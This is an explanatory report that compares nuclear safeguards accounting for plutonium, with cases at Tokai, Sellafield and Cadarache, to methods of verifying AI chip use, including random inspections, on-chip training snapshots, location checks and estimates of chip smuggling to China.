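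Some experts were more optimistic, including J. E. Lovett, whose article "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective" appeared in an American Physical Society newsletter in July 1990 (American Physical Society 1990). Detection depends heavily on the size of the plant. With a 1% error, a plant that handles up to about 270 kg of plutonium a year could detect the loss of 8 kg with 90% probability and 5% false alarms. Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai extracted 6.9 tonnes in about its first 25 years, an average of about 275 kg a year. The same percentage error is just tolerable at Tokai, but at Rokkasho dozens of bombs' worth of plutonium could go missing undetected. A compute balance would have the same difficulty as data centres grow.

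Lyman argued in 2005 that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of detection. This would not work for an annual balance at Rokkasho, where catching a theft of 8 kg 95% of the time would mean false alarms in about 94% of years without a theft. Kuperman and colleagues add that operators who face too many false alarms may ignore them or even switch off the detection system.

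A small MUF is also weak evidence that no plutonium was taken. CNIC's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, a table from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, lists a MUF of 1.0 kg for reprocessing in Japan's published 2004 accounts. But at a plant where sigma is 80 kg, a thief who took 80 kg would still leave a MUF of zero or less about 16% of the time, because measurement error would offset the whole loss.

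### Shortfalls at real plants

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. The government denied that anyone could have removed the plutonium illicitly, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). On 1 April it cut the figure to 59 kg and blamed a "computational error", according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

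The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, not MUF. The science ministry (MEXT) report *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003) defines this difference as the plutonium that power stations calculated was in their spent fuel, minus the amount the plant measured after dissolving the fuel. The power stations' figures came from computer models of their reactors, not measurements, so part of the gap was calculation error. Of the 147 kg that Japan removed from the discrepancy, 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed into americium and 12 kg was stuck to the fuel's metal tubes. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

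The IAEA had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples from the liquid waste tanks. It remained confident that no material had been diverted, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, and expected the corrected amounts to agree with its independent data. The IAEA's assurance is better evidence than the operator's explanation alone, but it came seven years after the sampling agreement and a quarter of a century after the plant opened.

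Another Tokai plant, which made fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides, had a problem with hold-up. Soon after it opened in 1988, the operators noticed plutonium powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where they handled it. With help from Los Alamos, they developed a system to measure the powder in place, but its error was about 15%. By 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, a 15% error would be about 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the theft of a significant quantity.

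The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the gloveboxes and measure the powder directly, but the operator refused. In May 1994, after the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, made the discrepancy public, officials confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 gloveboxes. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line", a spokesman said, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE (1994). The operator then closed the plant and spent $100 million cleaning out the old gloveboxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, which could still be more than one significant quantity. The IAEA aimed to detect a diversion of such material within a month.

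Britain's Sellafield site had two discrepancies in 2005. In February, an annual audit reported a MUF of 29.6 kg of plutonium. The Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium* reported that the UK Atomic Energy Authority called this "within international standards" and said there was no evidence of a real loss. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which ran the site, called the accounting system at its THORP reprocessing plant the most advanced in the world.

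A pipe at THORP leaked for about eight months before BNFL found the leak in April. The pipe fed one of the two tanks in which the plant measured incoming material, and it spilled 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. BNFL's safeguards department had noticed an abnormal shipper/receiver difference in March, before the plant's safety instruments detected the problem. Several of those instruments were broken. During the leak, an average of about three significant quantities of plutonium escaped into the building each month.

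Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, had access to the plant's accounts and aimed to detect a loss of 8 kg within a month. There is no sign that they found the leak any sooner. BNFL and Euratom had said in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" at THORP. After the leak, BNFL said its accounting system was not designed to track material that quickly. Kuperman and colleagues treat this as evidence that state-of-the-art safeguards fall far short of their goals. The leak is a fair test of how quickly a large loss showed up in the accounts, but a thief would have had reason to keep the monthly loss small.

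Euratom reported an unacceptable MUF at a plutonium fuel plant in Cadarache, France, in 2002 and did not accept the operator's explanation until 2004. The plant closed that year, and the operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. Two weeks into the clean-up in 2009, workers had collected 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. If so, the operator had underestimated the hold-up by 31 kg, nearly four significant quantities.

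How seriously an agency takes a discrepancy depends on the state involved as well as the size of the discrepancy. In 2011 the IAEA found a difference of 19.8 kg between declared and measured material at a laboratory in Iran that had handled natural uranium, and it had not fully resolved the matter by early 2013. The difference was about 0.2% of a significant quantity of natural uranium, which is 10 tonnes. Tokai's 206 kg was about 25 significant quantities of plutonium, but the IAEA never accused Japan of diverting any. Japan was cooperating fully and Iran was not, which is a good reason to treat the two differently.

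### Hiding a theft in the error or in the records

A diverter can use the balance in two ways. Suppose a plant should have 200 kg of plutonium left at the end of the year, and the operator secretly removes 8 kg.

In "diversion into MUF", the operator accurately reports the remaining 192 kg, so the MUF rises by 8 kg. The operator hopes that inspectors will attribute the gap to measurement error, which is very likely if sigma is 80 kg. Inspectors need a smaller sigma to detect this kind of diversion.

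In "diversion into D", the operator reports 200 kg, so the MUF is unchanged and the accounts balance, but some containers hold less than their labels state. Inspectors can catch this only by measuring containers themselves and comparing the results with the declared amounts. D is the difference between the two, which inspectors estimate for the whole plant from a sample. Precise accounts from the operator don't help, because the operator has falsified them.

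An operator could also take 4 kg by each method. The IAEA therefore calculates a second balance from its inspectors' measurements, which can reveal material missing by either method. But if inspectors haven't measured a category of material, they use the operator's figure, so any false entry carries over into their balance.

The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as discards to waste or radioactive decay, that an operator can alter to bring the MUF to a convenient value. An operator who had stolen 8 kg could hide the loss by recording an extra 8 kg as waste. Japan's correction at Tokai attributed 135 of the 147 kg to waste and decay. That doesn't suggest cheating, but it shows why the IAEA needed its own samples from the tanks.

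### Frequent balances and running totals

If an operator closes the balance more often, less plutonium passes through the plant in each period, so the measurement error is smaller. Miller found that weekly stocktakings would let the IAEA detect an abrupt diversion of 8 kg at a large plant. At Rokkasho, about 154 kg would pass through each week, so a 1% error would be about 1.5 kg. A weekly balance would detect a loss of 5.1 kg with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate.

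Weekly checks with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in 93% of years. To limit false alarms to one year in twenty, inspectors would have to lower the rate per check to about 0.1%, which would raise the detectable loss to 7.3 kg, only slightly below 8 kg. Checking every two weeks would be too infrequent even with a 5% false-alarm rate per check, because the detectable loss would be about 10 kg.

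A full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so a plant that did one every week would have no time to process fuel. The alternative is near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps the plant running and estimates how much material each piece of equipment contains. These estimates also have errors. One system at Rokkasho that measures plutonium in fairly pure mixtures has a total uncertainty of 6%. If a plant had 50 kg in its equipment at the start and end of each week and measured it with the same uncertainty, the combined error would be about 4.2 kg. The detectable loss would then be at least 14 kg, even if the plant measured all flows in and out perfectly.

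Frequent balances are much less effective at detecting a protracted diversion. A thief who took 8 kg over a year would remove about 0.15 kg a week, a tenth of sigma for a weekly balance. Inspectors can add the weekly figures into a cumulative MUF, which the IAEA examines along with trends over time. If the weekly errors are independent, sigma for the year is about 11 kg and the detectable loss is about 37 kg. If the error is entirely systematic, the detectable loss is again 263 kg.

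A running total for the whole year also has a weakness: apparent gains in the spring can hide a theft that begins in the autumn. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this. After each balance, the inspector updates a score:

new score = old score + MUF − k, or zero if the result is negative

An alarm goes off when the score exceeds a limit, h. The allowance k keeps ordinary errors from building up, and the reset to zero stops old gains from hiding new losses. A common choice is half a sigma for k and five sigma for h. For weekly balances at Rokkasho with independent errors, a standard approximation gives these results:

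| Steady loss per week | Average time to an alarm | Plutonium lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 years | None |
| 0.15 kg (8 kg a year) | 8 years | 64 kg |
| 1.5 kg (80 kg a year) | 10 weeks | 16 kg |

The test detects moderate, steady theft well, but a thief who worked slowly enough could collect eight bombs' worth of plutonium before it raised an alarm. It is also sensitive to systematic error. If a gauge overstated incoming plutonium by 0.5%, a plant with no theft would trigger a false alarm after about 38 weeks on average. Calculating the score is cheap, but the frequent, well-calibrated measurements it requires are expensive.

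### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Because accounting can't meet the goal alone, the IAEA also watches the material. At reprocessing plants, inspectors can put seals on tanks of plutonium solution and point cameras at the pool of spent fuel and the route to the cutting machine. These measures can reveal that someone opened a tank or moved fuel, even when the accounts are imprecise. But a plant has far too many pipes, valves and pumps for inspectors to seal or film them all. The IAEA Bulletin warned in 1990 that automation and remote handling might make nuclear material harder for inspectors to reach.

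The model safeguards agreement limits routine inspection of a plant handling plutonium to 30 × √L person-days a year, or 450 if that is more, where L is the larger of the plant's inventory and annual throughput in kilograms. For 8,000 kg, the limit is about 2,680 person-days, enough for seven inspectors on site every day of the year. Because of the square root, a plant that handles ten times as much plutonium can receive only about three times as much inspection, although its sigma is ten times as large.

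Plant owners have also resisted closer monitoring because they fear losing trade secrets. In 2004 Brazil kept IAEA inspectors from seeing equipment at its Resende enrichment plant, much of it behind walls and covers, before the two sides agreed on access later that year. At Rokkasho, the IAEA shares a laboratory with the operator instead of having its own. Lyman attributes this compromise to cost and convenience, and it raises the risk of tampering. The safeguards' developers wrote that the most important factor in their success was "open and full cooperation" among the IAEA, Japan and the operator. Lyman replies that such a system would probably fail with an uncooperative state, where safeguards matter most.

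Johnson accepted that the accounts at Rokkasho needed support from other measures and thought inspectors could carry out many of them during random, short-notice inspections. In a 2014 survey, Kuperman and colleagues reported that nobody had yet put those measures into practice.

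## Finding misused chips by random inspection

AI chips are easier to account for than dissolved plutonium because each chip has a serial number and is either in the rack where its owner says it is or not. An inspector can treat a data centre much as the IAEA treats a store of plutonium cans, picking chips at random and checking each one. Finding a single chip that its owner has moved or used for forbidden work is enough to open an inquiry.

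### The sampling formula

Suppose there are N chips, the owners have misused M of them, and an inspector picks n at random. Each pick has a chance M/N of hitting a misused chip, so the chance that all n picks miss is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. When M is a small share of N, this is very close to exp(−nM/N), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. So

detection probability ≈ 1 − exp(−nM/N)

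Rearranging gives the number of chips to inspect:

n ≈ k × N/M

where k is 2.3 for a 90% chance of detection, 3.0 for 95% and 4.6 for 99%.

In the derivation, the inspector can pick the same chip twice, which matters only when the sample is a large part of the stock. For 100 cans with four empty, the formula gives a sample of 58 cans, while the IAEA's formula gives 44. For millions of chips, the two give nearly the same sample size. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* explains that the IAEA's formula is also an approximation to the exact probability.

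*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Center for a New American Security, 2023) works through an example with one million chips under US export controls. Inspectors would need to check 229 chips for a 90% chance of detecting that smugglers had taken 10,000. Repeating this every six months would mean checking about 460 chips a year, or roughly one in 2,000, at an estimated cost of about $11 million a year, mostly for staff.

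For a given number of misused chips, inspectors must check the same share of the stock whatever its size, so the number of inspections grows in proportion to the stock. A 90% chance of finding at least one of 10,000 misused chips requires checking about one chip in 4,300, whether the stock is a million chips or a billion.

### Baker's estimate for the whole world

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, used this kind of calculation to ask whether inspecting the world's AI chips would be much more work than inspecting its nuclear material. He assumed that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, that inspectors wanted a 90% chance of detecting it, and that 2.5 billion chips could be used for it. The formula gives

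2.3 × 2.5 billion ÷ 100,000 ≈ 58,000 inspections a year

and ten times as many, about 580,000, if 10,000 chips are enough. For comparison, Baker estimated that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year, assuming full stocktakings at 80% of its 700 facilities and 250 items at each. Chip inspectors would therefore check between 0.4 and 4 times as many items.

Baker deliberately assumed a very large stock of 2.5 billion chips. At $1,000 each, they would cost $2.5 trillion, about what the world spends on all research and development. With the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, his method gives only 460 to 4,600 inspections a year.

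Baker also estimated that if each inspection idled 100 chips for a day, and AI chips produced the entire output of the world economy, inspections would reduce that output by 0.006%. He put the equivalent loss from nuclear inspections at 0.002%. He warned that all these calculations were extremely rough, but the margin is wide enough that the number of inspections is unlikely to be the main obstacle to catching violations of this size.

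### Shavit's snapshots

Checking a serial number shows where a chip is, but not what it has been computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips keep a record of their work for inspectors to read later.

Developers split a large model across many chips, so each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in control software pauses the chip at random moments and copies those weights to the developer's storage. The software also computes a hash of them, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and keeps the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next copy was due could load fake weights just before it.

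An inspector later picks chips at random from a register, confirms their serial numbers, looks for physical tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and a record of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Computers trusted by both sides verify this record, partly by repeating short stretches of the training, and check whether the run obeyed the rules. Inspectors have to examine the chips in person because an owner with unlimited physical access could probably defeat the control software, and most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

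Shavit's version of the formula replaces M with the number of chips a training run needs, multiplied by the chance that a chip holds a snapshot of the run. He assumed each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips in a 30-day run would hold at least one. The table gives his figures for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The third column follows from his assumption that an H100 runs at its peak speed.

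| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 30 days | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips in stock | Inspections a year, 10 million chips in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 120 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| PaLM (Google) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 990 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected larger model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 3,800 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected larger model | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 49,000 | 60 | 6,020 |

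Shavit also calculated the staff needed to monitor the whole world for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Faster chips make the task harder, because a violator needs fewer of them. Inspectors would check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector handled 1,000 of those, the regime would need 232 inspectors, compared with about 280 at the IAEA in 2021.

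Shavit calculated these figures for runs that reach twice the stated size, because a snapshot from the permitted part of a run does not prove a violation when the developer could have stopped there. Inspectors who wanted to catch a run at the stated size would have to check about twice as many chips, and they might find the violation only after the model was finished unless they set a lower threshold and sampled continuously.

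A developer gains little by changing the schedule of a training run. Running half as many chips for twice as long exposes each chip to twice as many rounds of inspection, and Shavit found that stretching a run raises the chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. Compressing a 30-day run into 10 days requires three times as many chips. Only about 63% of them would hold a snapshot, but that is still twice as many chips with snapshots as in the 30-day run.

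Shavit proposed a design with unsolved problems, not a working system. Nobody had a method of checking training records that was both efficient and hard to fool. The control software also couldn't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The scheme could then show only that no forbidden run had taken place on the chips the developer allowed inspectors to monitor.

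### Chips that are not on the register

Inspectors can only pick chips they know exist. If a violator takes half of the chips it misuses from outside the register, a sample designed for a 90% chance of detection has a 68% chance. If all of them come from outside, the chance is zero for any sample size. Registered chips that disappear are easier to catch, because the owner cannot produce them when an inspector asks.

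Shavit proposed building the register from the factories onward. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips of the necessary quality. Each company would be responsible for a chip until it recorded the chip's transfer to the next company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adopts a similar chain of custody and argues that random audits would probably be enough to reveal diversion, because a frontier training run needs so many chips.

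Neither measure accounts for chips that companies have already sold. Shavit noted that governments might be unable to find many of them, and Epoch AI has counted allegations that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or were missing by the end of 2025. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* still treats a central registry as something the American export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, could create. The agency's existing records show what companies have exported over the years, but not which chips are in a data centre now.

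### Inspections that miss misuse

So far the formula has assumed that an inspector who picks a misused chip always recognises it. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) relaxes this assumption for a different problem, finding nuclear warheads hidden in a constellation of satellites, where each inspection recognises a warhead only with some probability. If that probability is q, the chip formula becomes

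detection probability ≈ 1 − exp(−qnM/N)

If inspectors recognise misuse only half the time, they must check twice as many chips to keep a 90% chance of detecting it. Otherwise, the chance falls to 68%. The table shows how many chips they must check for a 90% chance of catching at least one misused chip in a hypothetical stock of 20 million.

| Misused chips | Inspections if they always recognise misuse | Inspections if they recognise it half the time |
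|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 460 | 920 |
| 10,000 | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 1,000 | 46,000 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 460,000 | 920,000 |

The required sample grows tenfold each time the number of misused chips shrinks tenfold. For 8 chips, enough for half of the innovations that Scher cites, inspectors would have to check about 5 million chips, a quarter of the stock. If they recognised misuse only half the time, they would have to check half the stock. Random inspection is therefore practical for catching large training runs, but not for catching a single small experiment.

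Doubling the sample works only if the failures are random. If a violator has a trick that fools every inspection, q is zero and no sample is large enough. A 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro alleges such a trick. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already smuggled to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that inspectors test whether equipment works, and suggests a cryptographic check of a powered-on chip as stronger proof of identity.

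It is harder to recognise forbidden use of a genuine chip that is in the right place. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, judged that data centre inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised training. Under a limit on research compute, a snapshot of the model weights on a chip wouldn't show whether the model was serving customers or doing research, because the weights are the same in both cases.

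If research is capped rather than banned, inspectors would have to estimate the share of chips doing research, because finding one such chip wouldn't prove a violation. Suppose a developer declares that 30% of its chips do research, and inspectors can always identify a chip's work. A random sample of 1,000 chips would give an estimate with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Inspectors could then detect a share about 5 points above the declared one with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate. To detect an excess of 1 point, they would need to check about 23,000 chips.

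### Choosing chips or choosing sites

The formula also assumes that inspectors pick each chip independently, which is expensive if they have to travel. Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 100 data centres, and one owner uses all 10,000 chips at its site for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 229 chips at random from the whole register, they have a 90% chance of including one from that site, but they have to visit about 90 sites. If they instead visit ten sites at random and check 23 chips at each, they check about as many chips but have only a 10% chance of visiting the right site.

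CNAS suggested that owners instead post the chosen chips to American government offices. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* develops this idea as "random return requests". An owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby embassy or consulate, too little time to retrieve it from another country. This would add little work for data centres. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, or nine in every 2,000. Inspections at the rate CNAS proposed would mean removing about one more chip in every 2,000 each year.

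Owners must not be able to predict which chips will be sampled or rearrange their chips after finding out. Baker recommended short notice and random timing. He suggested that data centres hold every chip for a minimum period after it arrives, so that an operator couldn't claim to have just shipped out the chips that inspectors asked to see. CNAS would inspect trusted cloud companies less often, which saves work but makes their data centres a better place to hide a violation.

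### Monitoring every chip

Since these 2023 proposals, researchers have emphasised monitoring every known chip more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count all the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Developers would then have to account for how they used the chips. It warns that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centres too.

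Baker's later work, a 2025 framework written with colleagues, likewise combines on-chip mechanisms with external equipment, such as network taps and power sensors, and with information from staff. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, five include tamper-proof cameras and six include challenge inspections, which investigate a suspicion about a particular site. Several include cryptographic proof of training, which is related to Shavit's scheme. *How to Catch a GPU* assumes that countries would consolidate their chips into monitored facilities, which would leave inspectors with fewer places to visit.

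Scher (2026) adds that monitored chips could provide evidence about hidden ones. A violator might develop a new method on a small secret cluster and then need a large, monitored one to train a model with it. Inspectors reviewing training on the monitored cluster could look for unfamiliar methods.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* keeps random return requests as one part of a layered system, which would use automatic location checks first and send inspectors where exports are risky or something looks wrong. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes, which limits how far away the chip can be. The checks could cover every chip connected to a network, and would cost less than $1 million to develop and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, and a skilled adversary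 could falsify the delays. Nvidia is developing a version, and in March 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

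## Chips outside any declaration: estimates of smuggling to China

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, and the largest known group outside any official count is in China. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but smugglers have still supplied Chinese buyers with Nvidia chips. Nobody has an exact count, so analysts estimate the number of smuggled chips from court papers and news reports.

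Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied more of China's compute than legal imports and domestic factories together. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it excludes the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allowed when Epoch AI wrote.

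### Two estimates of the same chips

Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling to China in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers in China.

On the supply side, it listed twelve cases from indictments and investigative reporting, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. About nine tenths of that total comes from the alleged Super Micro scheme involving dummy servers (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (111,000). Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

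Both patterns have parallels in nuclear inspection. Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips are an inventory difference, like material unaccounted for. The dummy servers resemble "diversion into D", with fakes in place of short-filled containers. The number of chips that reached China is uncertain in both cases. Epoch AI's estimates range from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips, and from half to all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

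Epoch AI then discounts the alleged number of chips for inaccuracy and divides the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators and journalists have found. In a rough calculation using the middle of each range, the cases come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and a 20% discount leaves about 150,000. If that is a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 600,000. Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

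The second estimate starts from the market in China, where selling these chips is legal. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range of 38 to 150 dealers by 204 to 12,000 chips a year each, with wider ranges for parts of 2025. It then scaled up the result to account for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

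The final figure is a weighted average of the two simulations, with more weight on the supply side. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two simulations are independent. Both simulations use some of the same cases and news reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

### Why the earlier estimates are lower

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their figure through 2025. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison. The yearly medians don't add up to the median for the two years combined because the distributions are skewed.

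| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Over both years, Epoch AI counts 23% more chips than CNAS (for 2024) and ChinaTalk (for 2025) but 47% more computing power, so much of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers moved. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that 83% were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed 67% and more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed about half were B200s and B300s, which are faster than the H100s that ChinaTalk mostly assumed. The Super Micro indictment and the *Financial Times*' reporting on the Chinese market support the newer mix.

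The three estimates agree within their margins, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its dealer numbers for 2024 and most of its volumes per dealer from CNAS.

### The documented share is not a detection probability

The documented 282,000 H100-equivalents are 43% of Epoch AI's central estimate, 97% of its low estimate and 18% of its high one. The 43% figure does not measure a verifier's chance of catching a hidden stock of chips.

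The calculation is largely circular because Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate to get its total. The median rate it assumed was about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. It based the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. If it had assumed that investigators find half of all diverted chips, its supply-side estimate would have fallen by about half and the documented share would have risen, with no new evidence about smuggling. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who compares smuggling to an iceberg and says that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of it is below the waterline, and nobody knows which.

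Even if correct, the documented share is a proportion of chips, whereas a detection probability is the chance that one check catches a violation of a stated size. Two very large cases dominate the share, and it also depends on when it is measured. Against the same total, it would have been about 21% just before prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment in March 2026.

Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Because investigators did not pick these shipments at random, their success with them is weak evidence about the rest. The number of false alarms is also unknown, so we can't tell how demanding the checks were.

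### Months or years to discovery

Court papers give clearer dates for shipments than for when officials became suspicious, so the time from shipment to indictment is an upper limit on the time to detection. In the Super Micro case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought the servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, ten months after the May shipments and more than fourteen months after any in 2024.

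Officials suspected the buyer earlier than that. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to the company and the indictment, and a check of the buyer's servers failed during that gap. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025, and that prosecutors say the team saw non-working replicas. A recording of 18 December allegedly shows one defendant, Willy Sun, helping to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026, the co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large.

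The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium metal within a month. For chips, the equivalent of conversion time can be just as short. Using Epoch AI's ratio of compute to dollars for the whole case, $510 million of servers is about 29,000 H100-equivalents. In a single cluster at 30% utilisation, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. The servers allegedly went to several customers, so a single cluster is a limiting case, and setting one up takes time. Even so, a violator could have finished a large training run long before the December inspection.

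The Megaspeed case shows that early suspicion doesn't guarantee a quick result. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring flagged suspicious activity. Agents inspected the company in June 2025, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list the same month. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight more months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. By early December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges.

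### Export enforcement and treaty inspection

American officials are trying to control chips in a country where they have no authority. China doesn't bar local dealers from selling the chips, and its government has never promised to declare them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*) that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no reliable way to know where a chip goes after the first export. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user.

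The checks that do take place are often weak. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept in-person inspections, but local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro often carry them out, and they have an interest in selling more. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. BIS is also short of resources, although Congress raised its 2026 budget by 23%, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes. Deterrence looks modest too. According to the indictment, in August 2025 a broker sent Liaw a government press release about other smuggling arrests, and he replied with sobbing emojis and carried on (Fortune, 2026).

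A treaty could remove several of these weaknesses by requiring China to declare its chips and allowing inspectors into its data centres. If every declared chip carried a tag, an untagged chip would itself be evidence of a violation, whereas a banned chip in Shenzhen today shows only that somebody abroad broke American law.

In another respect, a treaty would make the search harder. Smugglers need customers, so dealers talk to reporters, and Chinese universities name restricted chips in public purchase records. A government hiding a cluster from inspectors would avoid both kinds of exposure. The smuggling record is therefore poor evidence of how well treaty verification would work, though it shows that tens of thousands of chips can disappear from a supply chain without anyone raising a timely alarm.

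### How much outsiders can see

Public information also omits many clusters whose owners aren't hiding them. Epoch AI estimated that its public dataset of GPU clusters covered 10–20% of the world's total by computing power in early 2025. Coverage ranged from 43% for Meta to 10% for Amazon's cloud division and zero for Apple. The dataset included about 2% of the chips that Nvidia had designed for sale in China. A verifier who relied on public sources would therefore miss most legitimate clusters as well as the secret ones, and could not treat a cluster's absence from them as a sign of cheating.

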